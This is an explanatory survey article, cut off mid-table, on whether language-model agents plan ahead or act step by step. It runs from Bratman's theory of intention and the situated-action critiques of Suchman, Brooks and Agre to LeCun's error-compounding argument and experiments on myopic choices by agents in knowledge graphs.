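# Whether language-model agents plan ahead or improvise step by step

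## What it means for an agent to plan or to improvise

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. The model itself only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far. Software around the model, called the scaffold, turns some of this text into actions. It lists the available tools in the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, adds the output to the input and calls the model again. The full record of actions and observations on one task is the agent's trajectory.

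People use language-model agents to fix software, search the web and run experiments, and one task can take hundreds of rounds. Whether these agents plan in any serious sense is disputed, partly because people disagree about what "plan" means. An agent that repairs a program in forty steps may have considered the later steps from the start, or it may have done whatever looked sensible at each step, and both processes can produce the same trajectory.

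### The loop

The idea of an agent that perceives, thinks and acts in a cycle is older than language models. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) describes this cycle and contrasts two textbook approaches to the thinking step. A simple reactive agent follows rules that tie a condition to an action, as a thermostat does. A goal-based agent searches for a sequence of actions that reaches an objective. Language-model agents fit neither description well, because most of them have no separate search procedure built in. If they plan, they do so in the text the model writes or in the computation that produces the text.

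The usual form of the loop today goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, the sequence of all its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action *a*ₜ using a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). *ReAct* added a new kind of action, the thought, which is free text that doesn't affect the outside world but becomes part of the context for the next choice. The paper's example is a cook who has finished chopping and reminds herself to heat the water, or who finds no salt and decides to use soy sauce instead. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores.

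Thoughts in this scheme can set up a plan, track it or change it, but they can also just comment on the last observation, so using the loop doesn't show that an agent plans. It is also uncertain whether the thoughts caused the agents' success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success in the household game to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving reasoning with action. Both results concern models that are long out of date, but the same doubt applies to newer ones, because a sensible thought followed by a sensible action doesn't show that the thought produced the action.

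Reasoning models write far more before they answer or act. They learn to do so mostly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one method, in which the model produced 16 answers to each question and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between the prescribed markers, but not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and the model more often checked its work, reconsidered and tried alternatives. An agent can use this longer reasoning to try out an action in words before taking it.

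### A corridor, a key and a locked door

Suppose an agent in a corridor has to get into a room. It has read in the task description that the door is locked and five steps to the east, and that the key is three steps to the west. An agent that tries the door first, goes back for the key and then returns takes 21 steps, while one that fetches the key first takes 11. Both get in, so a benchmark that counts only successes would score them the same.

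The agent that heads straight for the door makes a greedy, or myopic, choice. It picks the move that looks best now, the one that brings it closer to the door, without considering how that move affects its later options. Lookahead means working out what an action would lead to and using the result to choose. The horizon is how many steps ahead the agent considers consequences. Its length depends on what counts as a step, so a claim that an agent looks ten steps ahead means little without the unit. The good route has fourteen steps if each move counts, including taking the key, turning it and stepping through the door, but three if each errand counts (get the key, open the door, go in).

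A plan is a representation of several future actions that influences which action the agent takes now. If an agent writes down a list of steps and then ignores it, the list is not a plan. A policy is any rule that maps each situation to an action, whether or not applying it involves looking ahead. Every agent has a policy, including agents that plan. An agent improvises when it chooses each action based on the current situation and no representation of later actions influences the choice.

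A model can also follow a trained routine, which is a useful sequence of actions that it learned in training and produces without working out the consequences at the time. For example, many stories and game transcripts show people finding a key and then opening a door. A model trained on enough of them can repeat that order without considering the particular door in its current task.

"Reactive" can also mean that an agent starts working only when an outside request or event prompts it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls most current agents reactive in this sense, though they may carry out long and sophisticated tasks once started. Such an agent can still plan.

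### What an intention adds

The best-known account of what planning does for an agent comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) and earlier work. Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future at all: "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" He answers that thinking often takes more time than is available at the moment of action, and that people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

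His example is an intention to fly home on Sunday evening. Having formed it, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves only the cab and the bus to compare. He doesn't keep reconsidering whether to fly, and when the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does. An intention is therefore a commitment that persists, excludes incompatible options and prompts reasoning about how to carry it out.

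Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the account into a design for an artificial agent. One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's plans, and a filter discards options that conflict with them. An override restores a discarded option when something important enough has changed. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders its plans at every surprise and gets little use from them. If it is not sensitive enough, the agent carries on when it should stop. The agent's plans are also partial, in the way that someone can decide to buy a book without choosing the shop or the card to pay with.

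In the corridor, an agent with this sort of intention should keep going for the key without reconsidering at each step. It should turn down an offer to trade the key for something shiny, and if the hook is too high, it should look for a chair. A merely reactive agent might do any of these things on a given occasion, but nothing about how it works requires it to.

On Bratman's account, it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when fresh deliberation would have favoured something else, because reconsidering takes time and effort. Suppose an agent on its way to the key passes an open window that offers a slightly quicker way in. A committed agent may well walk on, whereas one that decides afresh at every step climbs through and, in this case, does better. Persistence and good foresight are separate properties, so changing course doesn't show that an agent never looked ahead.

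A language model has its whole context available at each step, so it could arrive at the same plan repeatedly without carrying anything over from earlier steps. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models pursue goals in roughly this way. It is debatable whether this counts as persistence in Bratman's sense, but it is still planning if what the model works out each time represents later actions and guides the present one.

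### Telling lookahead from habit and luck

Fetching the key is a preparatory action, one that has no immediate use but makes a later step possible. An agent may fetch the key because it planned ahead, because it ran a trained routine, or because it happened to wander west. Repeating the run tests for luck, since an agent that picks its first direction by coin toss has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off west in ten out of ten runs.

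Repeating a trial doesn't help distinguish planning from habit, because habitual behavior is just as regular. A counterfactual test does help. The experimenter changes something the plan depends on, makes sure the agent has information about the change, and checks whether its behavior changes as the plan would require.

| Change | Agent that looks ahead | Routine "west, then east" | Routine "key, then door" |
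|---|---|---|---|
| The door is already unlocked | Goes straight to the door | Goes west | Fetches the key |
| The key hangs beside the door | Goes east | Goes west | Goes east |
| The goal is to read a notice on the near side of the door | Goes east, leaves the key | Goes west | Fetches the key |

Moving the key reveals only the cruder of the two habits, while unlocking the door or changing the goal reveals both, so testing one variation is seldom enough.

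Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the idea a formal shape. An agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other course would serve the agent at least as well. Write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for an alternative, *U* for how well things go by the agent's lights and *Y* for the outcome in question. Leaving out some refinements, the condition is

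E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it]

where E is the expected value. Let π be fetching the key first, π′ walking straight to the door and *Y* the door's being unlocked. With the door unlocked in any case, the direct walk costs five steps instead of eleven, so the condition holds and the agent intended to unlock the door. Now suppose the trip to the hook also wakes a dog. Guarantee that the dog wakes, and walking straight to a locked door is still the worse choice. Waking the dog was a side effect.

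This version depends on what the agent believes and wants. Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game, using an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in scattered locations, did change its behavior.

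The second agent may still not have looked ahead, because a rule such as "move towards the coin" is enough to pass that test. Passing shows sensitivity to an outcome, which is weaker than lookahead. Testing for lookahead requires a change that matters only several steps later, in a combination the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

The test can also err in the other direction. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence triggered a refusal. Experimenters therefore also need control changes, such as painting the door green, that alter the description but not the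 right plan.

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, habits are actions an animal performs without the goal in memory, and goal-directed actions can become habits with long practice. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the two standard tests for telling them apart. In one, the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal presses the lever, which is the counterpart of unlocking the door. In the other, the animal first eats its fill of the reward, so that the goal loses its value, and an animal that was pressing to get the food then presses less.

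Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that passing these tests can confirm goal-directed control, but that the field had no comparable criterion for showing that a behavior is a habit. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that fetches the key for an unlocked door may be running a routine, or it may have overlooked the line that mentioned the lock.

### Four separate questions

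Arguments about whether agents plan often conflate four questions that have different answers. The first is whether a model can write a valid plan when asked, such as "take the key, go to the door, unlock it, go in". The second is whether it forms such a plan without being asked. An agent could list those four steps correctly on request and still set off without a plan when left to itself. The third is whether it acts on the plan it has, since it might write "key first" and then walk to the door without the key. The fourth is how far ahead the plan reaches. An agent that manages one key and one door may fail when the key is inside a locked box whose own key is elsewhere.

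Applying evidence on one of these questions to the others requires further argument. A high score on written planning problems is weak evidence that an agent plans when it isn't prompted to. An agent that writes no plan down may still have one in its internal computation.

Each of the four can be a matter of degree. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats the length of plan an agent commits to as adjustable along a scale. At one end, the agent relies only on facts it has observed, heads for a nearby subgoal, such as an unexplored room, and then decides again. At the other, it fills every gap with an assumption, plans all the way to the goal and replans when an action fails. Agents that search a few moves ahead before each action fall between the two.

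The most cautious and the boldest agents had similar success rates overall in a game of finding a coin among nine rooms and in simulated household tasks. In the coin game, the cautious agents made far fewer failed attempts, while the bold ones needed about 40% fewer calls to the model, provided they had useful statistics about how the rooms usually connect. Without those statistics, most of that reduction disappeared. Hybrids with adjustable settings fell between the two.

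An agent that walks straight to the locked door hasn't necessarily failed to think. If nobody has told it about the lock, trying the handle is a good way to find out. An agent that does know about the lock can decide at the start to get the key and then open the door, and still improvise its route around a cleaning cart, much as Bratman's traveller leaves the choice of cab or bus for later.

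## Suchman, Brooks and the case that skilled action needs little planning

Bratman's traveller settles on a flight and leaves the choice of cab or bus for later. In the 1980s a group of critics argued that nearly all action is like the choice of cab or bus, decided only when the time comes. Most artificial intelligence researchers at the time assumed that purposeful behavior comes from working out a plan and then executing it. The critics thought this was wrong about people and a bad way to build machines.

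The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) opens *Plans and Situated Actions* by comparing two navigators. The European charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman took the comparison from other anthropologists and concluded from it that all action, "however planned or unplanned, is Trukese".

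### The photocopier study

Suchman worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Xerox had launched a large photocopier with an advertisement promising that users only had to press the green button, but customers complained that the machine was too complicated. In the later edition of her book, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she recalls persuading her colleagues to install one of the copiers at the center, where she filmed scientists and engineers struggling with it. Other colleagues then built a computerized "expert help system" for the copier, and the longest chapter of the 1985 report analyzes what happened when people used it.

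The system first asked about the job, for example whether the document was bound and how many copies the user wanted. The answers selected a plan, a series of steps that each had an on-screen instruction. Whenever the user did something the sensors could detect, the system went to the last step of the plan and checked whether its conditions held. If one didn't, the system went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed that step's instruction. This worked well when one pair of users decided to redo a job at a reduced size. Their document was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the system skipped the instructions for placing it and went straight to the Start button.

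Suchman mostly filmed first-time users in pairs, because two people sharing a job tell each other what they think is happening. She arranged the transcripts in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, the actions it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reason for the display. In *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), the text of a 1986 talk, she compares the second column to watching the users through a pinhole. The users' conversation, which was the best evidence of what they were trying to do, was all in the first column.

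One pair wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The instructions were to put all the pages in the feeder, but they put in only the first, as older copiers required, and pressed Start. One of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" The display showed that the copies had been made, which she took as a yes, so she replaced page one with page two. The system's plan now required an empty feeder, so it kept displaying the instruction to remove the originals. She thought she had already done that and waited for the machine to continue, but it would not continue until the feeder was empty.

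Another pair asked for five copies and became alarmed when they received one, though they had made no mistake. Because the document was bound, they first had to make a single loose copy, which they would then feed through the machine.

Suchman concludes that a plan can't specify how to apply it on a particular occasion. She calls plans "resources for people's practical deliberations about action". People use them to think ahead and later to explain what they did, but plans don't determine what they do in between. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler can see it. On this view, the vagueness of ordinary plans is useful, and the programmers of the time were mistaken in trying to remove it.

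The study is good evidence that a system following a plan will fail if it detects too little of the situation. It is weaker evidence that the users weren't planning. The woman with page two had concluded that she would repeat the procedure for every page, so she loaded the next page before being instructed to. Her plan was wrong, but it was still a representation of later actions that guided a present one.

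### Brooks's layers

Robots offered a more direct test, since a designer can leave the planner out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the usual design of the early 1980s. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and an execution system carried it out. Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work by behavior instead. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) lists his eight layers from the bottom up: avoid objects, wander, explore, build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world, and reason about how objects behave.

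Each layer connects the sensors to the motors. In the version published a year later, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the layers consist of simple modules that run at the same time and send each other small messages. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower one keeps running.

Suppose a robot has only the bottom three layers. The lowest keeps it from hitting things, the second sends it in a random direction now and then, and the third turns it towards any open space it detects in the distance. If someone puts a chair between the robot and a far doorway, the robot swerves around the chair and then heads for the doorway again. No part of the robot represents a detour, or even the chair as a chair, although an observer would naturally say that it planned a detour.

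Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. An internal model takes effort to build and goes out of date, whereas a robot that looks again gets the current state of the world. Brooks objected specifically to the assumption that a robot needs one objective model in which it identifies every object and tracks it over time, but critics often took the slogan as a ban on internal representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a look back at Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, quotes him on the complaint that he advocated "absolutely no representation".

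Brooks also includes planning in his list, as the seventh of eight layers. It sits on top of skills that work without it, so if planning fails, the robot can still avoid walls. It was unclear how much the upper layers would matter, because the 1986 robot wandered around a laboratory, which takes little foresight.

### Pengi and the directions to the subway

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes Pengi, a program that acts without plans in a setting where planning would seem to help. Pengi plays the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at hostile bees. Cubes slide in straight lines, so a cube can hit a bee only if the two are in line. In the paper's main example, no cube is in line with the bee, but one would be if the penguin first kicked it sideways against another cube.

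A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of it, kick it again. Pengi may well do the same four things. Its simulated visual system searches the screen for useful arrangements, and a fixed circuit with no memory links what it finds to an action. The arrangement of the two cubes sends the penguin to the first one. After the sideways kick, the screen shows a cube in line with a bee, which is enough to trigger the next kick, so Pengi doesn't need to keep track of which step it has reached.

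So a program can produce a sequence of four coordinated actions, including a preparatory one, without ever representing the sequence, which matters when inferring planning from an agent's behavior. But Agre and Chapman say the arrangements matter because of what is likely to happen next, and they complain that another researcher wrongly attributed to them a theory of action without anticipation. Much of the foresight was theirs, since they designed the circuit by imagining how games would go. Pengi also did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for.

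Their account of plans is close to that of Suchman, whom they thank. They contrast a plan as a program, which a simple mechanism executes exactly, with a plan as communication, which works like directions from a friend. Agre lived about three blocks from a subway station in Boston, on a route that was hard to describe without a map. Three people who didn't know the area got there using one sentence of directions. The sentence named a street that had no sign at the crossing, and it left out a fence they had to walk around and a parking lot they could cut across. They dealt with all of this when they came to it.

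The same thing happened among people playing video games together. When one player told another to turn left, the other often didn't do so immediately. She might deal with a monster on the right first, or go past the turning to collect something valuable and come back. Nobody thought she had disobeyed, although anyone comparing the instruction literally with her next move would have recorded a failure.

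Agre and Chapman accept that "many other activities do require plans", and that Pengi might need one if the game got harder. They deny only that the plan would determine most of what Pengi does.

### How large a table of reactions becomes

If Pengi can reproduce a four-step plan by reacting, perhaps reactions could replace plans altogether. Marcel Schoppers proposed something like this in the late 1980s. His "universal plans" give an action for every situation the agent could be in, including those it should never reach. In the corridor with the locked door, a universal plan would send an agent without the key to the hook and an agent with the key to the door. If the agent drops the key halfway, the first rule applies again and the agent goes back. The agent doesn't look ahead while acting because somebody already did so when writing the rules.

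Matthew Ginsberg objected that a plan covering every possible situation grows far too large. If *n* yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Twenty facts give about a million, and three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Only some tables can be described much more briefly than by listing every entry. With two actions to choose from, a table with 2ⁿ entries can be filled in 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways. A description *b* bits long can distinguish at most 2ᵇ tables, so most tables need about 2ⁿ bits, as many as the full list.

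Useful behavior is more regular than a randomly chosen lookup table, which gives some support to the case for reactive agents. Pengi's circuit refers to "the bee I am chasing" rather than naming individual bees, so one rule covers every bee in the game. This kind of shortening works well when the right action depends on a few features of the scene, and badly when it depends on how many distant facts combine. In the latter case, an agent that works out consequences when it needs them can be far smaller than one that stores the answers.

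### Is reacting a kind of symbol processing?

The best-known reply to Suchman came from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon's theory was that intelligence consists of processing symbols, meaning patterns that stand for things. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, answer the claim that a skilled person responds to the world directly. They argue that even when a driver rounds a bend without being aware of turning the wheel, an elaborate process has converted the image on the retina into a symbol for a curve, which then triggers the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left." In their view, the response seems direct only because the driver isn't conscious of these steps.

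In *Situated Action*, a reply with the same main title, William Clancey (1993) rejects the idea that processes in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people read and write.

This dispute matters less to the question of planning than it seems to, though, because showing that reactive behavior uses symbols doesn't show that it involves lookahead. Vera and Simon's driving rule is a policy, and a driver can apply it without considering anything beyond the bend. They say themselves that people often act without planning.

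Vera and Simon's argument about canoes is more relevant. In the 1987 book version of her report, Suchman imagined someone planning a canoe route down a set of rapids. Once in the water, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available". Vera and Simon reply that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. They add that stunt performers often say 99% of the work is in the planning. A good plan for rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off the route, and plans in artificial intelligence were often strategies for choosing each action using current information.

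By that last definition, almost any competent behavior follows a plan, including Pengi's, so part of the disagreement is about what "plan" means. The rest is about how much the early decisions matter. Vera and Simon note that Suchman accepted that a plan can set the conditions in which the paddling starts. If entering on the left bank keeps the canoe away from the waterfall, that decision may matter more than all the strokes that follow, even if the paddler improvises every stroke.

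### Things that are out of sight

David Kirsh objected to Brooks that some tasks depend on things the agent can't currently sense. A person who takes precautions against next month's danger has nothing in front of them to react to. The agent in the corridor has the same problem on a small scale. When it stands at the door, the key is eight steps behind it and perhaps out of view, so looking at the door won't show where the key is. Pengi avoids this problem because the whole game is on the screen.

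A stored note that the key is to the west may be enough to get an agent past this, and such a note is far less than a complete model of the corridor. But it is still a representation of something absent, and once a task depends on several such things and how they interact, the agent needs something more like the model Brooks wanted to avoid.

Many later robot designs combined reactive control with planning. In a typical three-layer robot, fast feedback loops handle movement, a middle layer selects which loop to run, and a slower planner works out longer sequences and passes them down as guidance.

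Belief-desire-intention architectures took another approach, close to Bratman's account of intention. Such an agent keeps a record of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. It also has a library of recipes that a programmer wrote in advance. The agent updates its beliefs, picks a recipe that suits the goal and the situation, commits to it and carries out a step. If a step is itself a goal, the agent chooses a recipe for it only when it reaches that step. For example, an agent committed to "get the key, then open the door" can leave open how to get the key until it finds that the key's hook is too high to reach.

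These agents persist and react, but most of their foresight may come from the programmer. Agre and Chapman had made a similar complaint about the "reactive planning" systems of the 1980s, most of which looked to them like the execution half of a planner with a library someone else supplied. The complaint would also apply to a language-model agent that follows a detailed instruction file from its user.

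### What carries over to language-model agents

These arguments were about people, robots and a video game, so applying them to language models is an extrapolation. Part of it is straightforward, because an agent that fixes software does much of what Brooks recommended. It can change a line without first building a complete model of the program, and it can list the files and run the tests again, which takes little effort and is more reliable than recalling earlier results.

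The lack of a body also matters little here. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real surroundings, and suggested operating systems and databases as alternatives. Many language-model agents now work in such environments. They do, however, face less time pressure. Pengi has to act before the bees arrive, whereas a source file usually stays the same while the model writes ten pages of reasoning. This weakens one of the main practical reasons for avoiding deliberation.

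Another difference is that a language-model agent chooses its next action from a transcript of everything so far, while Brooks's lower layers respond to current readings and Pengi's circuit stores nothing. The transcript lets the agent respond to a key mentioned about forty steps earlier. It also makes possible a mistake that a robot with no record can't make. If a file has changed since the agent read it, the old version is still in the context, and the agent may act on that instead of looking again.

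Suchman's pinhole also applies to language-model agents, though they have access to more than the copier did. The copier had no access to its users' conversation, while a language model could have read the question about four copies of the first page and might well have spotted the misunderstanding. But an agent still detects only what its tools return. Suppose a user asks it to correct a setting in every configuration file, and it finds only one of the three. The tests pass because they don't check the other two, which reinforces the error as the copier's display did.

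Suchman's claim that plans don't determine actions is harder to apply to language-model agents. In her account, a plan is a description that people produce before or after acting, while the action relies on skills that no description captures. In an agent, the same model produces both the plan and the action as text, and the plan is usually part of the input when the model chooses the action. The plan could control the action closely or hardly at all, and experiments are needed to find out which, because reflecting on the nature of plans can't settle it.

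The model also acquires its skills differently, learning first from written material, much of it tidy accounts that, according to Suchman, leave out the improvising. It might therefore be better at writing a plausible plan than at handling surprises while carrying one out. Reinforcement learning should narrow that gap. Both predictions are guesses from the theory.

Ginsberg's objection applies to the idea that a model acts from habit. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of a thousand tokens, so no model can store a separate response to each. A model that acts well in a new situation must therefore be generalizing. This rules out a simple lookup table, but it doesn't show that the model looks ahead, because a compact routine such as "find the key, then open the door" also generalizes.

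### What the critique predicts

If Suchman and Agre and Chapman are right about these agents, a written plan should shape which tasks an agent takes on and leave the details to the situation. An agent that writes "reproduce the bug, fix it, run the tests" should mostly keep to that order, but choose each command based on what the last one returned. Departures from the plan should cluster where the agent discovers something the plan didn't allow for. An experimenter could test this by replacing the plan and keeping everything else the same, which should change the agent's tasks but not how it handles an error message. If the tasks stay the same, the plan is having no effect. Any measure of plan adherence also has to allow for an agent that deals with an immediate problem before taking the next planned step, like a game player who deals with a monster before turning left.

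The critique also predicts that competence depends on feedback. One could test this by comparing an agent's performance when it must submit all its actions at once with its performance when it sees the outcome of each action before choosing the next. The test should use a task with no randomness and a complete description, because otherwise even a perfect planner would need feedback. An agent that plans well should then do almost as well without feedback, while one that relies on reacting should do much worse.

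Huang and colleagues' comparison of cautious and bold agents fits the critics' view that a long plan often adds little to the chance of success, though such a plan can save calls to the model. But an agent in their coin game could recover from most mistakes by trying another door. Even accurate feedback helps less after a mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

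## The argument that choosing one step at a time cannot be planning

An agent that can't undo its mistakes has trouble with long tasks, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this into one of the best-known arguments against language models, which are autoregressive (each new token depends on the earlier ones). In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he defines *e* as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

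P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that these models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability falls to about 0.13 at 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000. The same arithmetic applies if each step is an action rather than a token, so an agent that gets each action right 99% of the time would complete 100 actions without a mistake in about 37% of its runs.

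*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in reverse to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to *s*. With an accuracy of *p* per step, the limit is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% success rate, 99% accuracy allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 693. So even if the formula held exactly, it would set no fixed limit on the length of a task, and a small improvement in accuracy per step could make the longest manageable task ten times longer.

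LeCun also claims in his slides that language models can't plan, but the formula doesn't show this. A person with a perfect plan and a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step also has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes the same point about models. Compounding errors can stop a model from carrying out a plan, but the model may still have learned a good one, and a program that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake might recover it.

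### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A later version of his slide states the independence assumption next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

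Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, about half would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns.

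To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. These models' errors therefore aren't independent, and the formula's estimate is too optimistic.

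The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If LeCun's formula applied, that accuracy would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after any mistake, even if the agent later corrected it. Miranda suggests an alternative model in which the agent is either on track or off track and, when off, has some chance of returning at each step. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 20% chance of getting back. After 100 steps it has about a 95% chance of being on track, and this stays the same however long the task lasts. If the chance of getting back is only 1%, the chance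 of being on track after 100 steps is 57%. Miranda proposes comparing both models with real success rates, but reports no results.

An agent that runs tests and reads error messages gets regular chances to recover from its mistakes, though it has to have learned how to use them. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* considers a dataset of models' mistakes, each followed by the right continuation, but such a dataset would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning provides some practice at recovering without one, because the model trains on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

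*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as correct if it is within a set distance of the reference answer. For code, that distance can be the number of failed tests. Many different programs pass the same tests, so a token that differs from the reference is not necessarily an error.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. Uneven error rates don't help much by themselves, because when each rate is small, the chance of a perfect answer depends almost entirely on the expected total number of errors, however they are spread out. The argument therefore rests on a further hypothesis, that the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This is plausible for an essay with one thesis, but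 Arbuzov and colleagues infer it from other people's results rather than measuring it directly.

### A good-looking action with a poor future

Fixing slips in execution doesn't help an agent that consistently prefers the wrong action. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases a different argument on this problem, which can arise even when the agent executes every step perfectly.

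Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions:

| Action | Pays now | Pays later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

An agent that compares only the immediate payments takes A and ends up with 5, when it could have had 11. Its arithmetic is correct, but it should have compared the total payments.

Wang and colleagues claim that language models reason in this way, giving each available action a score *û*(*s*, *a*) for how good action *a* looks in situation *s*, then picking the action with the highest score. The score might reflect how plausible the action seems as a next step. They include step-by-step written reasoning, because the model still chooses each step by how good it looks at that point. Their environments have no randomness, and the agent has access to the result of every action, so ignorance of the environment can't explain a failure.

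They prove three propositions. The first is that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. For any score that ranks action *a* above action *b* in some situation, and for any *M*, there is an environment in which following the score earns nothing while the best policy earns at least *M*. The proof places a reward of *M* one step after *b* and nothing after *a*. In the table, raising B's later payment from 10 to a million would make no difference to an agent that only compares 5 with 1.

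The second proposition is about beam search, which keeps several partial sequences of actions instead of one and extends those with the highest accumulated scores. Suppose the beam keeps eight sequences, and the agent can choose among one good action with a score of 0 and nine decoys with a score of 1. Decoys fill all eight places, so the search discards the good action before reaching its reward. A wider beam would avoid this trap, but enough decoys can fill a beam of any fixed width.

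The third proposition shows that one step of lookahead, meaning one step beyond the action under consideration, can be enough. An agent that simulates each action and what follows it discovers the reward behind *b* and chooses correctly. In the table, the agent has to add the later reward to the immediate one and compare 5 with 11.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

To test whether real models fail in this way, Wang and colleagues used knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts. To answer "Which university did this film's director attend?", an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the university. Harder questions need more links. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing facts couldn't explain a failure.

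The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers kept the model, the agent design and the scoring the same, and changed only how the agent chose its next link. It either took the link with the highest score (greedy choice), ran a beam search of width eight, or simulated two steps ahead (lookahead). As questions required longer paths, accuracy fell quickly with greedy choice and beam search, and more slowly with lookahead.

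The researchers also looked for "myopic traps" at the first step. A link counted as a trap if it was among the highest-scoring options but led somewhere much worse than an alternative did, such as a part of the graph from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. Every question in this test had at least one first link that wasn't a trap and led to the answer. The results below are averages over three sets of questions. FLARE is Wang and colleagues' own planning method.

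| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
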